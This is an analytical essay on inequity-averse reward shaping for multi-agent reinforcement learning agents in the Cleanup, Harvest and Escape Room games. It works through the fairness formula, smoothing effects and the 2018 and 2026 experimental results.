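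Oddly, an agent may therefore know exactly how much another agent has been earning without knowing where it is. Demir and colleagues object that this information is often unavailable in realistic settings, and that relying on it conflicts with the idea of independent agents that see only part of their world. The objection is fair if the aim is to build agents for use outside a simulation. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether a dislike of inequality can produce cooperation at all, since a simulation can supply whatever information the agents need.

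### Five agents and one fine

This example shows how the terms interact. Five agents, A to E, have been eating apples, A faster than the others. A's smoothed reward is 10 and everyone else's is 4. All five have α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, and γλ is 0.975. A eats an apple in the first step, and nothing happens in the second. In the third, B hits A with the fining beam, which gives A a reward of −50 and B a reward of −1. Nothing happens in the fourth.

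| | Step 1: A eats | Step 2: nothing | Step 3: B fines A | Step 4: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed reward of A | 10.75 | 10.48 | −39.78 | −38.79 |
| Smoothed reward of B | 3.90 | 3.80 | 2.71 | 2.64 |
| Smoothed reward of C, D and E | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| Subjective reward of A | 0.66 | −0.33 | −266.19 | −210.79 |
| Subjective reward of B | −8.56 | −8.35 | −5.28 | −4.17 |
| Subjective reward of C, D and E | −8.56 | −8.35 | −0.56 | −0.54 |

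In step 1, A's smoothed reward becomes 0.975 × 10 + 1 = 10.75, which is 6.85 more than each of the others has. A's penalty for being ahead is 0.05 × 6.85 = 0.34, so the apple is worth only 0.66 to A at that step. Each of the other agents is 6.85 behind A but not behind the other three, so its penalty is 5 × 6.85/4 = 8.56. In step 2, no agent earns anything, but they all still receive slightly smaller penalties.

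The fine in step 3 leaves B better off. Firing reduces B's reward by 1 and puts it 1 behind C, D and E and far ahead of A, but its subjective reward is −5.28, compared with −8.14 if it had not fired. With these weights, and with the other three agents level with B, firing raises B's subjective reward within the step only if the target's smoothed lead is more than about 4.2 apples. An agent with no aversion to being behind would only lose 1 by firing, so it would have no immediate reason to fire.

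C, D and E gain even more than B because they get rid of A's lead without giving up any reward to fine A. Aversion to being behind therefore gives agents a reason to punish, but each would still prefer to free-ride on another agent's punishment.

The formula also magnifies the fine in this example. A loses 50 once, but it also receives a penalty of about 216 at that step because it is so far behind. If nobody earns anything afterwards, the penalty shrinks by only 2.5 per cent per step, and the fine's effect on A's smoothed reward takes about 155 steps to shrink from 50 to 1. During that time A is ahead of nobody, so it receives no penalty for being ahead, and every apple it eats reduces its penalty for being behind. Because A has more reason to eat immediately after the fine than before it, the fine can only teach A to hold back by making it avoid the behaviour that led to the fine.

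### The full cost of an apple

The penalty at step 1 understates what an apple costs an agent that is ahead, because the apple stays in the smoothed reward. An extra apple widens the lead by 1 at first, then by γλ, then by (γλ)², and so on. If the agent stays ahead of everyone, the total extra penalty is

β(1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …) = β/(1 − γλ).

At γλ = 0.975, this total is 40 times β. An agent also discounts later penalties when it learns, which multiplies each term by a further power of γ and reduces the total to β/(1 − γ²λ). The following table gives both totals for β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, where an apple is worth 1.

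| Fraction surviving each step (γλ) | Steps until half is left | Total penalty from one apple | The same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.975 | 27 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5 | 2.51 |

Once γλ passes 0.95 (or 0.96 if the agent discounts the penalties), the total penalty exceeds the value of the apple. An agent that is ahead of everyone and expects to stay ahead then does better by leaving the apple alone, even if eating it harms nobody.

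The value of λ therefore matters, but Hughes and colleagues do not give it where they set out the formula. They call it a hyperparameter, meaning a setting fixed before training. The nearest guide is *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), which has several of the same authors and uses the same two games. It smooths rewards in the same way, with a single factor of 0.975 in place of γλ, and uses a discount factor of 0.99. The earlier experiments may not have used the same setting, but if they did, a leading agent's total penalty for collecting an apple was about twice the apple's reward, or 1.44 times with discounting.

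The same factor appears when agents earn rewards at steady rates. Once the sum has settled, an agent that earns r per step has a smoothed reward of about r/(1 − γλ). If it earns one apple per step more than everyone else, its penalty is β/(1 − γλ) at every step. The formula therefore works like the one-shot model applied to reward rates, but with both weights multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). These products can be called effective weights. When Mohamed and colleagues combine smoothed rewards with an agent's estimate of its future reward, they account for the same effect by multiplying the estimate by (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ), which puts the two on the same scale.

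The 2018 setting for β, 0.05, is below the average of 0.331 that Nunnari and Pozzi found in people, but its effective value at γλ = 0.975 is 2. That is about six times the human average and twice the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt imposed. The limit was meant to rule out the kind of behavior an agent shows when it refuses a harmless apple. The effective α is 200, more than 400 times the human average of 0.467. To match the human averages at this rate of smoothing, a designer would need an α of about 0.012 and a β of about 0.008.

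*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) repeats the assumption that β is below 1 when it introduces the formula for learning agents. This limit means little once rewards are smoothed, unless it applies to the effective weight. Two research groups that both report β = 0.05 may be testing very different penalties if they smooth rewards differently.

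The calculation assumes that the lead lasts. If the others eat soon afterwards, the lead disappears and so does the rest of the penalty. An agent that is ahead of some and behind others faces both terms. Suppose a fraction p of the other agents are ahead of it and a fraction q are behind, and that this order does not change. An extra apple is then worth

1 + (αp − βq)/(1 − γλ)

before discounting. For an agent with effective weights of 200 and 2, the apple is worth −1 if everyone else is behind, 49.5 if one of the other four is ahead, and 201 if all four are ahead.

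Aversion to being ahead makes the leader want to eat less, while aversion to being behind makes the others want to eat more. In Harvest, where the group needs restraint, a large weight on the second aversion (α) can therefore help only through something other than eating, such as the fining beam.

A large effective β has its own drawback, because it can discourage any agent from eating first. If nobody has eaten and the effective β is 2, the first agent to eat gains 1 and loses 2, unless the others soon follow. A group in which nobody eats could therefore be stable even with plenty of apples in the field. All the smoothed rewards would be 0, so the agents would incur no fairness penalty, but they would also earn nothing. The penalty is zero for any equal outcome, good or bad, so only the ordinary reward for apples favours the better one.

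### When cooperation pays in the short term

The effective weights show what an apple is worth to one agent, but not whether a whole group would cooperate. Hughes and colleagues approach that question with a Schelling diagram. They argue that the penalty can make cooperation pay in the short term, before any of its benefits have arrived. (Their supplement swaps the symbols for the two weights. Here α remains the aversion to being behind and β the aversion to being ahead.)

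For simplicity, the argument assumes that the group is large enough that one agent's choice barely changes how many cooperate or what the others earn. It also assumes that everyone either cooperates or defects, and that the payoff curves are straight lines. In the short term, defecting earns g more than cooperating. Let x be the fraction of the other agents who cooperate.

With aversion to being ahead alone, a cooperator pays no penalty, because nobody earns less. A defector is ahead of every cooperator by g, so its penalty is βxg. Defecting therefore gains the agent

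g − βxg = g(1 − βx).

This is negative, making cooperation the better choice, only if x is greater than 1/β. Since x cannot exceed 1, β must be greater than 1. The size of g does not matter, because a larger gain from defecting also creates a larger lead.

This condition is stricter than the one for people in a public goods game, where β only had to exceed 1 − a because the contributor immediately got back a fraction a of every token. In the short-term argument, a is 0 because the apples have not yet grown. Aversion to being ahead can then never be enough if β has to stay below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt required. If agents compare steady rates of income, however, the effective weight has to meet the condition, not β itself. A β of 0.05 is too small on its own, but smoothing can multiply it by more than 20, which brings the effective weight above 1.

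Even then, an agent gains from cooperating only if enough others already cooperate. At an effective β of 2, more than half must cooperate, and at 1.44, about 70 per cent must. In the terms used for social dilemmas, the penalty removes greed (the incentive to exploit a group of cooperators) but leaves fear (the incentive to avoid being the first to cooperate among defectors).

Aversion to being behind works in the opposite direction, and it supports cooperation only through fines. Without fines it discourages cooperation, since a cooperator is behind every defector and could escape the penalty by defecting too. Suppose cooperators fine only defectors, and each defector loses F. An agent then does better to defect if F is less than g, because defectors are still ahead, and to cooperate if F is greater than g, because defectors fall behind. The weight α affects where this switch happens only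 by giving cooperators a reason to fine.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that aversion to being behind makes cooperation the better choice when cooperators are few. One way to get this result is to assume that the fines on each defector grow with how much a cooperator minds being behind. A cooperator's penalty for being behind is proportional to α(1 − x)g, so it is largest when most agents defect. If F = k(1 − x)g, where k increases with α, then cooperation is the better choice when x is less than 1 − 1/k. The next table shows how much an agent gains by defecting when g is 10. The last column subtracts only the fines, since the other penalties do not change which choice is better.

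| Others who cooperate | Aversion to being ahead, β = 0.6 | Aversion to being ahead, β = 2 | Fines, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 | 8 | −8 |
| 30% | 8.2 | 4 | −4 |
| 50% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 5.8 | −4 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.6 | −8 | 8 |

At β = 0.6, the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, defecting is always better for an agent than cooperating. At β = 2, defecting is no longer better once more than half of the others cooperate. With fines, defecting is better only when more than half of the others cooperate, because cooperators have little unfairness to respond to when few agents defect, so they issue few fines.

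The result for fines depends heavily on how cooperators share out their punishment. If there are 10 cooperators and 90 defectors, each cooperator has to punish nine defectors. Suppose each cooperator fires the beam in proportion to its own penalty, and the hits are spread evenly over the defectors. If x is the fraction of cooperators, the fines per defector are then proportional to x(1 − x)/(1 − x) = x, so they are smallest when cooperators are few. To get the opposite result, each cooperator has to fire more often as the number of defectors grows. This is possible in a group of five because firing the beam sacrifices so little reward, but in a large group, which the result assumes, a few cooperators could not hit everyone often enough.

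The two halves of the table seem to complement each other. Fines could get cooperation started, and aversion to being ahead could then sustain it. Giving the same agents both weights does not simply combine the benefits, however. Wherever fines are too weak to remove the defectors' lead, each cooperator still pays a penalty for being behind them. Cooperation then pays only if

βx > 1 + α(1 − x), or x > (1 + α)/(α + β).

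With effective weights of 200 and 2, more than 99.5 per cent of the others would have to cooperate. In a group of five, a single defector breaks this condition, much as a single free rider could end cooperation in the public goods game without punishment.

The conditions may be less strict for an agent that is still learning than for one choosing between two finished policies. Hughes and colleagues point out that a learning agent has to discover how to defect by trial and error and will do it badly at first. If the penalty sufficiently reduces the gain from defecting, these early attempts may not be worthwhile for an agent that already cooperates, even though skilled defection still would be. A β below the threshold could therefore help preserve cooperation. It would do less for a group that has yet to start cooperating, because cooperation also takes practice.

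The argument fits Harvest better than Cleanup. All the agents in Harvest can cooperate in the same way, by leaving sparse patches alone. In Cleanup, if everyone cleans all the time, nobody eats. A successful group needs some agents in the river and others in the field at any given moment, so there will usually be a gap between their rewards. An agent that eats while others clean can reduce its penalty by eating less or by helping to clean, which gives the others more to eat. Hughes and colleagues expect agents to learn to clean through trial and error because they think it is the fastest way to reduce the penalty. But cleaning narrows the gap only after apples grow and other agents eat them, whereas if an agent stops eating, its lead immediately stops growing.

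### Why the penalty changes what is optimal

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster. A robot that has to reach a distant door may learn sooner if it also receives a small reward for each step towards it. But the robot may then learn to walk back and forth, collecting the small rewards forever instead of reaching the door. Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, avoids this problem.

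The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the door. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, these extra rewards almost entirely cancel. The first two, for instance, add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), so the potential of the middle state drops out. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the discounted total is always −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still the best. In a game with several agents, each agent's best reply to the others stays the same, and so do the stable outcomes.

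A potential-based version of the fairness penalty could use minus the current penalty as its potential, provided the state included the smoothed rewards. With β = 0.05, γλ = 0.975 and γ = 0.99, an agent that started level with the others and ate one apple would lose about 0.05 in reward when its lead opened up, then receive a small positive reward at every step as the lead faded. The discounted sum of these rewards would exactly cancel the initial loss, so the agent would get an immediate signal that it had moved ahead but no net penalty for eating the apple.

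In the 2018 formula, no later reward offsets the penalty. The formula subtracts 0.05 from the agent's reward, then 0.049, then 0.048, and so on, for as long as the agent remains ahead. The discounted total of 1.44 depends on what the agent did, so it can change which policy is best. Mohamed and colleagues build their fairness rewards in the same way and describe them as reward shaping that is not potential-based, because a social preference is supposed to change which policies are optimal.

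If agents in a social dilemma defect because defecting is best for each of them, the fairness penalty has to change which policy is best. A shaping method that preserves the best policy can only help them learn to defect sooner. But changing the best policy means losing the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. Badly chosen weights can make it optimal to refuse harmless apples or to give up reward to fine a leader, and more training would then make the agents better at doing so.

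Hughes and colleagues credit the penalty with a second effect, as an "early warning system" that arrives when an agent takes too much rather than hundreds of steps later, when the apples have run out. A better-timed signal could help even without changing the agent's best policy, if restraint was already in the agent's interest. This was true of Perolat and colleagues' single agent, which learned to harvest sustainably when it had the map to itself. In a group, the penalty changes both the agents' incentives and the timing of what they learn from, so a rise in cooperation could come from either or both. To find out how much the timing matters, Hughes and colleagues trained agents whose penalty arrived late.

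## The original experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues used one basic design, and the delayed penalty was a variation on it. They put five agents in each game. At every step, each agent chooses one of eight to ten actions, including moving, turning and firing a beam. Each agent has its own neural network, trained with A3C on 24 copies of the game running at once. The comparison agents learn the same way, but from extrinsic reward alone.

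The researchers tried a range of weights and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. One set of graphs shows agents that mind being ahead, and another shows agents that mind being behind. The researchers chose the weights and measured the results in the same games, so the graphs show how well the penalty can work after tuning.

The 2018 paper gives its returns as learning curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several of its authors, later gave numerical values for the final collective returns of inequity-averse agents, alongside those of self-interested A3C agents and agents that earn a bonus when their actions change what other agents do. The table also includes the self-interested agents of Wang and colleagues, whose learning rates and similar settings evolved during training.

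| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Self-interested, evolving settings | 0 | 400 |
| Inequity-averse, 2018 | 275 | 750 |
| Rewarded for influence, best version for each game | 392 | 1,073 |

These values are approximate and the training methods differ, so only large differences are meaningful. The fairness penalty roughly tripled the A3C return in Cleanup and raised it by about 55 per cent in Harvest. The figure of 400 in Harvest is a useful floor because, according to Wang and colleagues, a group collects that much if everyone eats as fast as possible. The influence bonus did better in both games, so five agents could earn more than they did with the fairness penalty. The comparison also gives only one number per game for inequity aversion, so it does not show the most important result, that a different kind of inequity aversion helps in each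 game.

### Cleanup

When all five agents in a group are averse to being ahead, they learn to keep the river clean. Two of them consistently clear large amounts of waste, and the group's collective return is far higher than that of self-interested agents. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes this as one of the first ways to get learning agents to cooperate in Cleanup.

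Hughes and colleagues consider the penalty an unambiguous signal in Cleanup, since cleaning reduces it. They also think it helps that several agents clean early in training, before they have learned much. That seems plausible, since an agent acting at random will sometimes fire its cleaning beam at the river. Aversion to being ahead can then preserve this early cooperation.

The reason the two cleaners keep cleaning is less obvious. Once an agent in the river has fallen behind everyone else, it gets no penalty for being ahead, so an apple is worth its full reward of 1. The formula gives it no reward for staying in the river. It may clean because it eats some of the apples that grow afterwards, or because it has learned that moving to the field soon puts it ahead of another agent, which is penalized. The researchers measured the group's return, the amount of waste cleared and the equality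 of returns, which show that the group cooperates but can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Aversion to being behind does not increase cooperation in Cleanup. It gives a cleaner a reason to fine the agents eating in the field, but the fines do not make cleaning more attractive to them. An agent that runs away from the beam leaves the river as dirty as before. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that punishment might push agents to try new behaviour.

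### Harvest

The results in Harvest are nearly the reverse of those in Cleanup. When all five agents are averse to being ahead, the group eats slightly more apples, earns a slightly higher return and spreads its harvest slightly more evenly over the episode than a group of self-interested agents does. Aversion to being behind improves the results much more, even when only one of the five agents has it.

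Hughes and colleagues explain the weak first result by saying that aversion to being ahead gives a noisy signal in this game. The penalty depends on how many apples an agent has eaten recently, even though the damage depends on where it ate them. Suppose one agent takes five apples from a dense patch that quickly refills, while another takes the last apple in an isolated patch. The first agent moves ahead and is penalized. The second does permanent damage but receives no penalty if it was behind the others, so neither agent learns much about which apples to leave.

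The penalty also disappears if everyone overharvests equally. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every method tested in Harvest, including inequity aversion, led to high equality, but the inequity-averse agents left hardly any apples on the map by the end of the game.

An agent that is averse to being behind fines agents that pull ahead, and those agents learn to avoid the behaviour or places that get them fined. In Harvest, staying away from the punisher can itself be cooperative, because it leaves apples unpicked, and those apples help new ones grow. This is probably the main reason the same fines work in Harvest but fail in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that punishers have a motive not to fine each other, since a punisher may retaliate.

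The paper describes the punisher as policing the commons, but it punishes agents for being ahead in recent reward. It has the same incentive to punish an agent that has eaten sensibly from a dense patch as one that has ruined a sparse patch, provided both are equally far ahead. The method works to the extent that the agents eating the most are also the ones doing the damage. That is likely in Harvest, where an agent gets ahead by eating quickly, but it would not hold in a game where some agents were better at finding food.

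The fines also take away a large part of the reward, so the group eats many more apples than its collective return suggests. Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating "grossly inefficient". At 51 units for each successful hit, 15 hits in an episode would take 765 units from the group, slightly more than the whole return of 750 in the table. The punisher therefore looks much better when judged only by apples eaten than by what the agents earned.

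Hughes and colleagues compare these losses with laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishment. In Fehr and Schmidt's explanation of those experiments, however, everyone contributes in the stable outcome because they expect free riders to be punished, so nobody has to carry out the threat. The agents in Harvest can't reason about a threat in this way. They have to learn from fines they have received, and any agent that keeps experimenting will keep provoking new ones. Fining also takes very little reward from the agent that does it, so the result does not establish that a lone punisher could keep order if fining took more from the punisher or less from the target.

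The Harvest averages are harder to interpret because of how the researchers selected their runs. Sometimes one agent never learns to collect apples, which leaves more for the other four and makes it easier for them to harvest sustainably. The group then scores very well without having learned to cooperate. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* discards such runs and reports that Hughes and colleagues did the same. This keeps accidental successes from inflating the average, but it also selects runs by their outcome, which could distort the comparison if the fairness penalty itself makes agents more or less likely to stop collecting apples.

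Later researchers have had more trouble getting inequity aversion to work in Harvest. For example, Mohamed and colleagues tested a version that did no better there than ordinary PPO agents.

### Delaying the penalty

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the penalty has to arrive soon after the behaviour that caused it. In Cleanup, they delayed the penalty for being ahead and measured the collective return. In Harvest, they delayed the penalty for being behind and measured how many apples the group ate. The delay removed the benefit in both games.

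The learning method helps to explain why. A3C reinforces an action when A, its measure of how much better things went than predicted, is positive. It calculates A from the next k steps:

A = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀),

where u is the subjective reward at each step and V is the network's estimate of the reward still to come.

Suppose k is 20. If an agent eats an apple and the penalty starts at once, the 20 rewards that determine A include the penalty, so it directly lowers A for eating. If the penalty starts 50 steps later, none of those rewards includes it, and it can affect A only if V(s₂₀) already predicts it. The network would first have to learn this prediction from experience, and the agent would go on eating in the meantime.

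In Harvest, the timing also affects whom the punisher fines and when. If the punisher reacts to another agent's lead only after that agent has stopped overharvesting, the fines no longer closely follow the overharvesting and may even discourage something harmless the agent is doing by then.

The experiments show that timing matters, but delaying a penalty also weakens the incentive, because discounting shrinks later penalties. For a delay of 100 steps, multiplying the weight by about 2.7 would offset the discounting and better isolate the effect of timing.

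A delayed penalty is also harder to predict from what the agent observes. Normally, the smoothed rewards an agent observes determine its current penalty exactly. If the penalty arrives late but the smoothed rewards stay up to date, the agent sees the current gap but is penalized for an earlier one. An agent that has just fallen behind the others may still receive penalties for having been ahead, which could teach it the opposite of what was intended.

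The delay test also doesn't show that a timely signal would be enough, because the immediate penalty changes the agents' incentives as well. The potential-based version of the penalty would allow the reverse experiment, since it keeps the signal prompt but removes its lasting effect on reward. If groups cooperated with that version, better timing would be the main benefit. If they did not, they would need the change in incentives too, as the theory of social dilemmas suggests.

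### Apples in two rooms

Cleanup and Harvest mix fairness with foraging, cleaning and punishment, so it is hard to tell whether an individual agent acts as the formula predicts. Hughes and colleagues so built three simpler games modelled on dictator experiments. In each, two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button that one controls. The game ends when they have collected all the apples.

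In the Dictate game, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press its button at any time to send every apple it hasn't yet eaten to the right room. In the Give game, both agents start with apples, but the left agent has twice as many. It can press its button to add apples to the right room without giving up any of its own. In the Take game, the left agent again has twice as many, but the right agent has a button that destroys all the apples still in the left room.

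A self-interested agent has no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the A3C agents behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in the Give and Dictate games, even though in Dictate this could only reduce the number of apples they ate. Agents averse to being behind pressed it in the Take game, where it destroyed another agent's apples without gaining them any.

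The games are very different tests if one applies the original one-shot formula to the final totals. In the Give game, the left agent loses nothing by helping, so even a tiny β is enough to make it press. In the Take game, a tiny α is enough to make the right agent press. If the right agent has 10 apples and the left agent has 20, the right agent ends with 10 whether or not it presses, so it loses nothing by removing the other agent's lead.

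The Dictate game is the only one in which an agent actually gives up reward by pressing. As in the human dictator game, the one-shot formula favours sharing only if β is above 0.5, although smoothing lowers that threshold.

These results are good evidence that the penalty changes behaviour in the intended direction in simpler games, without a river, regrowth or a fining beam. They are weaker evidence that the agents resemble people. In human dictator experiments, most people offer between 10 and 50 per cent of the money, while the comparison here is mainly of how often agents press a button. The Dictate game would allow a closer comparison of amounts, because the left agent could choose almost any division by pressing sooner or later.

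No human comparison existed for the larger games at the time. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* notes that Cleanup had become a popular setting for using learning agents to model human cooperation, although nobody had tested such a model against human players in that game.

### Mixed groups and exploitation

Hughes and colleagues also varied how many of the five agents had each aversion. In Harvest, a single agent averse to being behind can make a large difference because it influences the others by fining them. Aversion to being ahead restrains only the agent that has it, and in Cleanup it produces cooperation only when nearly the whole group shares it. They describe agents averse to being ahead as "quite exploitable".

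Under the formula, a selfish agent can eat while others clean without any penalty for being ahead. Its presence also weakens the penalty for each averse agent, which has one fewer companion it can be ahead of. The table shows this effect for agents that mind only being ahead, with an effective weight of 2 (β = 0.05 at a γλ of 0.975). It assumes that the selfish agents are ahead of all the averse ones and covers the averse agent that has eaten the most.

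| Selfish agents in the group | Others behind the leading averse agent | Value of one more apple to it | The same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | −1 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

With no selfish agents, the leading agent has a clear reason to stop eating and do something else, such as clean. If the leading agent discounts later penalties, one selfish agent removes most of that reason and two remove all of it. The exact numbers depend on the smoothing factor, but the value of an apple always rises as selfish agents join. Increasing β could restore the restraint, but it would also give the selfish agents more restrained companions to exploit.

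A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues recommended accepting it but asked what the method was for. Someone who controls all the agents, as in robot football, could simply train them on the group's total reward. If someone controls only some of the agents, the reviewer asked, "isn't advantageous inequity aversion a bad idea since it makes one very exploitable?" If the aim is to study how such a trait could evolve, the paper should report what each type of agent earns in a mixed group, because evolution would favour the type that earns more.

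In the final paper, Hughes and colleagues concede the point about exploitation and list it first among the method's limitations. They add that a designer also has to choose the mixture of agents, particularly in games where outcomes are unequal. They say they want to understand which individual dispositions allow groups of people to cooperate, and to build agents with similar dispositions. Training every agent on the group's reward would assume the altruism whose origin they want to explain.

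That is a reasonable answer for a study of human cooperation. Their practical objections to a shared reward vary more in strength. One is that an agent gets credit for apples that others collected while it did something useless, and that this gets worse in larger groups. The fairness penalty has a related problem because it also changes when others eat, but an agent still gets the reward for an apple only when it eats the apple itself.

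Another objection is that agents may have no access to the group's total reward, for example because individual rewards are private. This counts just as much against the fairness penalty. Each agent observes everyone's smoothed reward, and anyone who knows γλ can recover agent j's latest reward from two successive values:

rⱼ(t) = eⱼ(t) − γλ eⱼ(t − 1).

Adding up the results for all five agents gives the total that was supposed to be private.

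Hughes and colleagues also argue that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to the particular agents they train with. But the agents that Hughes and colleagues made averse to being ahead depend on the other agents sharing that aversion, so this argument gives little reason to prefer such agents for use with unfamiliar ones.

The mixed-group results do not answer the reviewer's question about evolution, because they measure how well the group does, not how the averse agents do compared with the selfish ones. A lone punisher in Harvest, for instance, may raise the group's harvest while earning less than the agents it restrains, because it loses reward for each hit and the others get the extra apples without that loss. Inequity aversion could then benefit every group that contains it and still die out within each group.

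Wang and colleagues later tested something close to this by letting the agents' social rewards evolve. When the researchers selected agents by individual return and matched them at random, the social rewards tended to become selfish. These groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without social rewards, and only moderately better in Harvest. When they still selected by individual return but matched cooperative agents with one another, the agents earned very high returns.

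## Repeating the test in 2026: weights, group size and hidden rewards

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues published a much more thorough test of the fairness penalty. They mainly asked whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. For comparison, they also trained agents with the 2018 penalty, which uses the true rewards. These agents did well in Cleanup, as in 2018, but in Harvest they did worse than agents with no penalty.

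### How the new test worked

Every agent was an independent PPO learner. Cleanup used a map of 25 by 18 squares, usually with five agents, and Harvest used a map of 16 by 38 squares with seven. Mohamed and colleagues added a third game, Escape Room, which comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). At each step, every agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to a door. Pulling the lever gives a reward of −1. If at least half of the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. With five agents, three have to pull, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Self-interested agents get about 0, because pulling the lever only helps others.

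Aversion to being ahead can solve this game. Suppose β = 1 and α = 0, the weights that worked best with five agents. Two agents pull the lever, two wait at the door, and the fifth stays put. The door remains shut, and the fifth agent receives a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5 for being 1 ahead of each agent that pulled. If the same thing happens on the next step, its lead is almost 2 and the penalty is almost 1. Pulling the lever would have reduced its reward by 1 once, with no penalty, because it would have been ahead of nobody. Going to the door is still worthwhile, since an agent there keeps 10 − (3 × 11)/4 = 1.75 when the door opens. But if nobody pulls, everyone is equal and no agent has a reason to start.

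Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each game and group size. They tried each setting in three runs and scored it by its average result minus one standard deviation, which favours settings that work consistently. They then trained agents from scratch with the best setting in eight new runs. They selected the best setting once by collective return and once by Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls towards zero if any agent earns almost nothing. The new runs protect better against lucky results than the 2018 procedure did, although they use the same games as the tuning.

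### The 2018 penalty in Cleanup

The next table gives the collective return in Cleanup for agents with no penalty and agents with the 2018 penalty. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Agents | No penalty | 2018 penalty | 2018 penalty, per agent | 2018 penalty, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 273 | 216 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 193 | 96 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 49 | 11 |

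With five agents, the penalty nearly quadrupled the return, so the 2018 result in Cleanup holds up with a different learning method, but it depends on a small weight. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating and collected nothing in any of the tuning runs, which left them equal but with no reward. For three and seven agents, Mohamed and colleagues settled on β = 0.03, a little below the 0.05 of 2018, and α = 0. The tuned penalty in Cleanup therefore applied only to being ahead, as did the one that worked there in 2018.

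The penalty helps less in larger groups. Total return was highest with five agents, but return per agent fell as the group grew, and with seven agents the penalty made no clear difference. In Escape Room, five agents with the penalty reached the maximum total return of 17, but ten agents reached only 3.8 out of a possible 45.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a larger group gives each agent more agents to fall behind, though they did not test this. The explanation does not fit the weights they report for Cleanup, because an agent loses no reward for falling behind when α is 0. Even if α were above 0, the formula would divide the penalty by the number of other agents. The wide interval for seven agents suggests that some groups learned to cooperate and others did not. Larger groups may have more trouble starting to cooperate.

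### The 2018 penalty in Harvest

In Harvest, seven agents earned 211 with no penalty and averaged −1,935 with the 2018 penalty. Only fines can bring a group's score below zero. Mohamed and colleagues report that the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

The average is misleading, however, because its 95 per cent interval is ±4,576. Seven of the eight groups ending near 0 and the other near −15,500 would produce an average and interval of these sizes. At 51 units per hit, a return of −15,500 takes about 300 hits in an episode. The agents therefore probably stopped eating in most runs and kept hitting each other in one. Choosing the weights by Nash welfare gave a similar result, −1,678 ± 3,990.

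The formula makes such fights possible. Suppose all seven agents have a smoothed reward of 0, and one of them receives a fine of 50. It is now 50 behind each of the other six, so its penalty is 50α. If it hits one of them in return, it loses 1 for firing and ends up 51 behind five agents and 1 behind the sixth. This reduces the penalty to α(5 × 51 + 1)/6, or about 42.7α, so retaliating raises its total reward immediately if α is above about 0.14. The agent it hits then has a similar reason to fire. The targets of a lone punisher have no such reason to retaliate if they don't mind being behind.

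The result also comes from a limited search, since Mohamed and colleagues tried 40 settings in Harvest, spread over about a dozen kinds of agent. They do not report which inequity weights they chose. An agent with both weights at 0 is an ordinary PPO agent, and a group of those earned 211, so very small weights should earn about the same. The experiment shows that the 2018 penalty can fail badly in Harvest after some tuning, but not that it fails with every choice of weights.

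### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

Demir and colleagues avoid the need for other agents' true rewards by having agents share information locally. Mohamed and colleagues instead have each agent judge the others by its own experience.

During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all the other agents, but not their rewards. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation, and applies that model to the other agents. If eating an apple has given it a reward of 1, the model should predict 1 when another agent eats an apple. The agent adds these predictions into a smoothed reward for each of the others and uses the smoothed rewards in the ordinary fairness formula.

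The penalty stays off for the first 20,000 steps so that the model has time to learn. Each agent also keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and continues to train the model on them. Without these, an agent that spent all its time cleaning would soon have no recent examples of eating, and its model could lose the ability to predict the reward for eating an apple.

This method does not offer much privacy. When all agents get the same reward for the same events, a good model reconstructs the rewards that were supposed to be private. The model also needs the other agents' observations, which could be more sensitive than their rewards. The method is useful if agents can watch one another but have no common way to report rewards.

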